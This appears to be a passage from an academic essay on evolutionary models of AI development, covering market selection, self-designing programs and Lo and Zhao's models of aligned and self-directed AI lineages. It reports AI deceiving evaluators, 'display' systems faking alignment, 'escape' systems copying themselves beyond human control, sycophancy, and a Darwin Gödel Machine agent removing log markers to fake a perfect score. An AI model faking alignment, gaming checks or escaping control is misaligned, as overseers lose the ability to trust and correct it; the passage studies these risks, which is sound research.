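The question came up again in *PNAS* in 2026. In April, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discussed a breeder scenario and an ecosystem scenario for evolving AI, and Boudry published a reply in July. In the breeder scenario, people decide which systems reproduce, and Boudry and Friederich's account of domestication fits this case. In the ecosystem scenario, systems spread according to how well they copy themselves and compete. Lo and Zhao cite both the April paper and Boudry's reply on whether people will keep directing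 AI's evolution or whether it will become increasingly autonomous.

A developer in a breeder's position can decide how many policies to deploy and in what shares, but nobody makes that decision in an ecosystem. Several types might coexist in an ecosystem, but some could live at the expense of others, as hawks do with doves. The argument from nature fits ecosystems best, but it doesn't guarantee that the variety will be good for the people living in them.

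### When the market chooses among developers

Customers and investors choose among developers, which may limit a developer's own freedom to choose. Products vary, descend from earlier products, and some sell better than others, so markets can also meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments to hand more decisions to AI systems, and to adopt the most effective agents even if those agents are deceptive.

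A developer that pays to deploy several policies could lose market share to one that deploys a single policy. Suppose two developers start with equal shares of the market. The first trains one policy and grows by 20 per cent a year, while the second trains and tests two policies and grows by 10 per cent. After ten years, the second developer has 30 per cent of the market. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in the single policy bankrupts the first developer. The first developer has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding this for those ten years. If the bankruptcy came after a century, which is the average wait, the second developer would by then have about one customer in 6,000.

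The pressure is stronger if outsiders bear the harm, because the developer might then survive the failure too. Rivals are also likely to copy whichever method sells best, which would add to the similarity that Hubinger expected.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and a serious accident can ruin one. Their example is Pan Am, which went bankrupt after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing and the legal settlements over its security failures. Nuclear power also became safer as it developed, although some early critics had expected competition to lower its standards. In both industries, regulation and legal liability helped determine which companies did well.

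Boudry and Friederich also see two reasons why AI may be harder to regulate. It has far more uses than a reactor, and therefore more ways to fail, and engineers don't understand the inner workings of a trained network as well as those of an aeroplane. Boudry and Friederich don't think either difference would make selection favour selfishness. Farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing how inheritance worked, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

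The comparison with airlines is also weak for the choice between one policy and several, because passengers and regulators can judge an airline by a long series of flights, in which separate accidents show how careful it is. A flaw that makes every copy of a policy fail at once causes no earlier failures, so customers have nothing to punish beforehand. Competition probably gives developers good reasons to reduce ordinary mistakes but much weaker reasons to pay for protection against simultaneous ones. A regulator could strengthen those reasons by making developers pay in advance for the risk, much as Beale proposed for banks.

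### AI systems that design their successors

People may also lose part of the choice to the AI systems themselves. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a world in which each program designs its successors while people decide how much computing power they get. The amount of program *n* in the next generation is

the sum over all programs *m* of (chance that *m* designs *n*) × (fitness of *m*) × (amount of *m* now).

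Fitness here means the computing power that people allocate to a program's descendants, but how a program works determines how likely each possible descendant is. In biology, mutations are mostly small and reversible, so a population can settle around a fitness peak. Harris instead models the programs as an endlessly branching tree in which no design recurs.

Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because a program may design worse successors. What matters in the long run is a quantity that Harris calls the lineage exponent. If *Z*(*s*) is the total size of a program's lineage after *s* generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is the value that

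*Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*)

approaches as *s* grows, provided it settles down at all. It is the geometric mean, over generations, of the average fitness in the lineage.

If a program has a fitness of 2 and its descendants all have a fitness of 1, its lineage will stay at size 2. The lineage of a program with a fitness of 1 whose descendants all have a fitness of 1.1 will overtake it in the ninth generation. People who compared only the two original programs would prefer the first, even though its lineage ends up smaller.

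One of Harris's examples shows how this process removes variety. Every program has two possible successors, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The original program has a fitness of 1, and the size of the change starts at one half and halves with each generation. The best line approaches a fitness of 2, but descendants of the worse first successor can never reach 1, whatever choices follow. That branch produces descendants forever, but its share of all programs falls towards zero. The same happens to any later branch that begins with the worse successor.

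Harris proves that fitness concentrates on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A population in which every program has nearly the same fitness might still be varied, since programs can reach the same fitness in different ways. But selection will not preserve differences that don't affect fitness. A developer who wants those differences has to allocate computing power in a way that preserves them, for instance by keeping the best program in each of several categories, as MAP-Elites does.

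People may reward something different from what they want. If deceiving evaluators adds to a program's fitness, selection favours both real ability and deception. A program with 75 points of ability and 10 of successful deception will beat an honest one with 80 points of ability. Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined computational tasks rather than relying on human judgement. Harris's model assumes that programs do not change how they design successors after observing people or each other. It also leaves out communication between programs, which already matters, since the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face was communicating.

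### When people restore the copies that helped them

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* describes a model in which shared failure encourages good behaviour. Lo and Zhao call an instance aligned if it spends part of its resources on a service to people, and self-directed if it spends everything on making more copies of itself. Every instance in a lineage inherits the same probability of acting in the aligned way, so the lineage follows a randomising policy.

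Occasionally a fault in the shared weights or infrastructure disables every instance at once, and the instances then depend on people to restore them. If people mostly restore those that have been helpful, being helpful works as insurance. Let *p* be the chance of such a failure per generation and *c* the fraction of its resources that an aligned instance gives up. People restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Let *a* be the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. The aligned share that makes the lineage grow fastest is

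*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1),

or the nearest possible share if this is below 0 or above 1. The formula applies when *s* is more than one half and people give no other rewards.

If *p* is 5 per cent, *c* is 10 per cent, people judge perfectly and the lineage cannot restore itself, half of the instances act in the aligned way. The aligned share falls to 38 per cent if people judge correctly 90 per cent of the time, and to zero if they do so less than about 74 per cent of the time. Even with perfect judgement, it falls to zero once the lineage can restore itself about 53 per cent as well as people can.

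All this assumes that instances choose separately. If they all take the same action in each generation, no mixture can act as a hedge, and selection favours either complete alignment or none. With the same failure rate and cost, and if people judge perfectly, selection favours complete alignment as long as the lineage's ability to restore itself is below about 16 per cent of people's ability to restore it. Acting together can therefore raise the aligned share from half to all when the lineage depends heavily on people, or lower it to zero when it depends on them less.

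The half-aligned mixture is best for the lineage's growth, but a developer trying to prevent harm has no reason to accept self-directed behaviour from the other half. Lo and Zhao show that the aligned share that selection favours can be too small for the human population to survive. When they drew parameter values at random from illustrative ranges, the share was large enough in only 2.4 per cent of draws. They warn that this figure does not estimate how likely the outcome is in reality.

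People can do better by also rewarding aligned instances in ordinary times. If their judgement is perfect and the reward at least makes up for what the instances lose by helping, complete alignment grows fastest and the mixture disappears. Developers can already give such a reward simply by running more copies of the policies that behave well.

Distinguishing aligned from self-directed instances takes effort, however, and Lo and Zhao let people differ in whether they make that effort. If everyone benefits equally, people who skip the effort do better than those who make it, and careful judgement dies out. This resembles the careful developer's problem in the market, and it is another reason the human side of the choice may change.

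### How a mistaken evaluator makes policies alike

Designed variation and prior testing are advantages only if the developer is aiming at the right thing. In their model of agent-directed evolution, Lo and Zhao examine what happens when it is not. In each generation, an agent generates *n* variants of its behaviour, and each closes a random fraction of the gap to a target, up to a maximum of ρ. An evaluator keeps the variant closest to the target, and learning closes a further fraction λ of what is left. If *U* is the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1, the gap that remains is

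(1 − λ)(1 − ρ*U*) × the previous gap.

With λ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the gap shrinks on average by about a third per generation with one variant and by about half with ten.

Now suppose the share of copies that should send a document has risen from 40 to 60 per cent, but the evaluator's target is 70 per cent. After five generations, the agents reach an average of 66 per cent with one variant per generation and 69 per cent with ten, so the extra variants leave them further from the right share. Real performance improves until the share passes 60 per cent and then gets worse, while the evaluator's measure keeps improving. Lo and Zhao prove that, in general, more search brings the agents to the wrong target faster and does not correct the target.

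Natural selection can correct the mistake in this model, because it depends on how many offspring the agents actually leave, but only if some lineage has kept the right behaviour. If one individual in 10,000 still sends 60 per cent of the time, its descendants take about 400 generations to become as numerous as those that send at the evaluator's target of 70 per cent. If the target were 61 per cent, they would take about 44,000 generations. Such a slow correction is tolerable if only the loss of growth matters, but an error that barely affects growth could still do serious harm to people. If the developer has trained every copy towards the evaluator's target, no lineage with the right behaviour remains for selection to favour.

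Deliberate choice can destroy variety even when the developer starts with plenty of it. If three policies send 20, 40 and 90 per cent of the time, and each round of training moves them halfway to the evaluator's 70 per cent, then after five rounds they send 68, 69 and 71 per cent of the time. All three now make the same mistake, though they may have different architectures and come from different companies.

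Choosing among finished policies can have the same effect. For example, a developer might ask a panel of users to rate 100 candidates, 20 of which flatter their users. If the panel gives flatterers ten extra points, and the candidates' scores otherwise differ by less than ten, the five with the highest ratings will all be flatterers. Five candidates chosen at random would all be flatterers only about once in 4,900 draws. The developer might deploy the top five believing that their differences protect it, even though it selected them for a fault they share. OpenAI's sycophantic update had a similar origin, since part of its training rewarded what users liked.

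Replacing people's opinions with an objective test, as Harris suggests, helps only if the test measures the right thing. Lo and Zhao describe an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments that was supposed to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. It got a perfect score by removing the log markers that revealed such claims.

Using different evaluators for different policies might preserve useful variety better. If one evaluator's target is 50 per cent and another's is 70, equal numbers of copies from each will send 60 per cent of the time on average, the right share. Growth in the model depends only on that average, so the two errors cancel. They would not cancel if both evaluators erred in the same direction, as two panels of flattered users would. A developer can also keep a few sites on a policy that neither evaluator shaped and compare accidents there with accidents elsewhere.

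A developer might try to make up for a weak evaluator by punishing bad results more severely. In the coevolution paper, Lo and Zhao compare four inherited types of AI. The self-directed type ignores people's wishes. The compliant type really serves them, which reduces its growth by 10 per cent. The display type loses 15 per cent of its growth by working to look aligned, and the escape type loses 20 per cent by copying itself where people cannot stop it. The evaluator misjudges the self-directed and compliant types 10 per cent of the time, and the penalty is the share of new copies that people withhold from an instance they judge self-directed. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of what the self-directed type would achieve without penalties.

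| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

The self-directed type wins if the penalty is below about 12 per cent, and the compliant type wins if it is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Above that, the display type wins, because the evaluator's mistakes hurt the compliant type but not the display type. The population would eventually consist almost entirely of systems that pass the evaluation and still behave as they did before. Improving the evaluator does more good than raising the penalty. If it misjudged 5 per cent of cases instead of 10, compliance would win at every penalty above about 11 per cent.
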